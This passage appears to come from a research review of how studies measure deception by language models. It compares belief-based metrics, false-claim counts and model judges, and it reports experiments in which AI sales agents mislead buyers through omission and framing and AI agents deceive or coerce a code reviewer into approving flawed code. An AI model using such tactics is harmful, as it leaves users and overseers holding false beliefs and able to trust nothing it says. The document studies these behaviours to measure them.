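Harm to beliefs matched people's ratings better than harm to payoffs in every scenario, which fits the view that a lie can deceive without making anyone worse off. A combination of the two matched them better still, but the researchers fitted it by regression, which gave it an advantage over either measure alone.

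The 2025 study used longer conversations between language models. One model played a seller showing a house, a nutritionist, a charity worker or a negotiator dividing up items, and another played the listener. Twenty people rated 60 of these dialogues, 15 from each task, again from 1 to 5. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the ratings with five measures:

| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
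|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Size of the changes in the listener's beliefs, in either direction | 0.74 |
| Share of messages that a model judged deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of messages that a model judged false | 0.61 |
| A model's average rating of how deceptive the messages were | 0.58 |

The second measure, called "deceptive regret", differs from the lost payoff in the 2024 study. The two studies therefore don't show whether belief misalignment matches people's judgement better than lost payoff does when both are applied to the same conversations.

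Belief misalignment also leads by only a small margin. If each dialogue counts as one independent data point, the 95% confidence interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the runner-up's value. The runner-up did surprisingly well for a measure that doesn't distinguish informing someone from misleading them. It gives a high score to the honest seller who corrected the buyer about the garage and basement. Perhaps most of the large belief changes in these dialogues happened to be for the worse, or perhaps people find a speaker suspicious when the listener's mind changes a lot.

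Measuring the listener's beliefs can reveal deception that a search for false statements would miss. In a sample conversation, a sales agent knows that a laptop is heavy, has a short battery life and has no touchscreen. When the customer asks about the screen, the agent praises its "responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop is light, has a long battery life and has a touchscreen, yet the model used to check each message for deception detects none.

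These results have several limitations. The study relied on a language model's guesses about what the listener believed, not on measurements of real people's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues note that people interpret deception differently, and that their measures may miss manipulative framing or deliberate ambiguity. They also left out cases where a listener infers one feature from another, because people would find these hard to rate reliably. Many of the hardest cases of deceiving with the truth are of this kind. In one example they give, a seller truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms.

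Some of the scores are hard to interpret as amounts of deception. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.47 on the house task when told to lie to the buyer and 0.75 when told to be honest. The researchers suggest that models told to be honest may add too many caveats. The measure also ignores intentions, so a score may reflect a listener's misunderstanding.

The published scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original house scores mostly ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers stretched that range to fit 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score 0.67. The average house score was 0.42, which would mean that buyers usually ended up closer to the truth. The rescaling wouldn't affect the correlations, but it would make the average a poor measure of how often models deceive.

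### What studies in 2026 count

Studies of language models usually report a rate of deception, which depends heavily on what they count as deception. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI agent could influence another, for example by getting a reviewer to approve code with a security flaw. It distinguished persuasion by argument, deception by false information, and coercion by threats or costs. Openly closing a bridge would fit none of these, since it involves no argument, falsehood or threat.

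A language model checked each statement against the documents for the scenario and counted it as false only if they contradicted it. Omissions, misleading framing and selective quotation of true facts didn't count. Smith and colleagues list strategic omission and misleading true statements among the techniques of deception, but they didn't score them. After the conversation, they also asked the influencing agent whether it had said anything that it believed to be false. These are the results for the three tasks with a reviewer:

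| Instruction to the agent | Conversations with a false claim | Conversations with a false claim where the agent also admitted to saying something false |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to influence | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Persuade without making anything up | 56.7% | 18.4% |
| Deceive | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| Coerce | 42.2% | 19.8% |

Requiring an admission cuts the rate for persuasion by about two thirds. It excludes some honest mistakes, but also lies that the agent won't admit. In conversations where the models had been told to deceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims 18% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 100% of the time. A study that required an admission would therefore make Gemini look more deceptive because it was more candid.

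The rule also excludes claims that nobody can check. Many code reviewers approved a flawed program partly because the agent described how the company would use it, which the agent had no way of knowing. The documents didn't contradict these descriptions, so the rule didn't count them as deception. Under Carson's definition, an agent who asserts such things without believing them deceives if they turn out to be false, as Michael does in the bridge example.

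Smith and colleagues asked 247 people to check whether the model had followed its rules when scoring. These people judged 85% of the false-claim findings correct, although two people checking the same findings agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Their answers don't show whether the rules themselves match what people ordinarily call deception.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, use a much broader definition. They count any output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model has an aim in producing it. This includes fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. On omission, they side with Chisholm and Feehan against Mahon. All 50 of the benchmarks (standard tests for language models) they reviewed tested fabrication, but only 18% tested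 omission and three touched on pragmatic distortion, so most miss some kinds of deception under this definition.

Suppose a sales agent writes 100 replies. Ten contain lies, 15 contain honest mistakes, 20 leave out a defect the customer would want to know about, and 5 are true but deliberately misleading. The other 50 are fine. Every faulty reply leaves the customer with a false belief.

| What counts as deception | Measured rate |
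|---|---|
| A false claim | 25% |
| A false claim that the agent admits it didn't believe | At most 10% |
| Any output that leaves a false belief, including by omission | 50% |

Other studies use definitions between these. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) include deliberately misleading framing, but exclude ordinary errors, harmless omissions and legitimate withholding, such as protecting private information or openly declining to answer. Under these rules, the rate for the sales agent would be at least 15%, and up to 35% if the agent left out the defects on purpose.

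Counting omissions requires a judgement about what the speaker should have said, and language models sometimes set the standard too high. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that a model used as a judge sometimes scored replies higher for omission than a person did. These replies included everything the user needed but left out some details the judge had been given.

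*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares two sets of instructions for such a judge. The set that was better at handling partial omissions agreed more often with a human rater and gave slightly higher deception rates for medium-sized models. With that set, the judge still made the mistake of calling some replies deceptive when the human rater did not. One of these replies warned of danger on a delivery route without giving the exact risk of 35%.

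None of these counts shows why a model produced a misleading statement. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that broad definitions based on outcomes are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to identify the reason. A model may repeat a common misconception because it appeared often in the training data, or choose a false statement because of its expected effect on the listener. The causal-game definition of intention suggests a way to distinguish these cases. Researchers could fix the listener's decision in advance, give the model this information, and check whether it still produces the false statement. If it doesn't, it probably produced the statement before to influence that decision.
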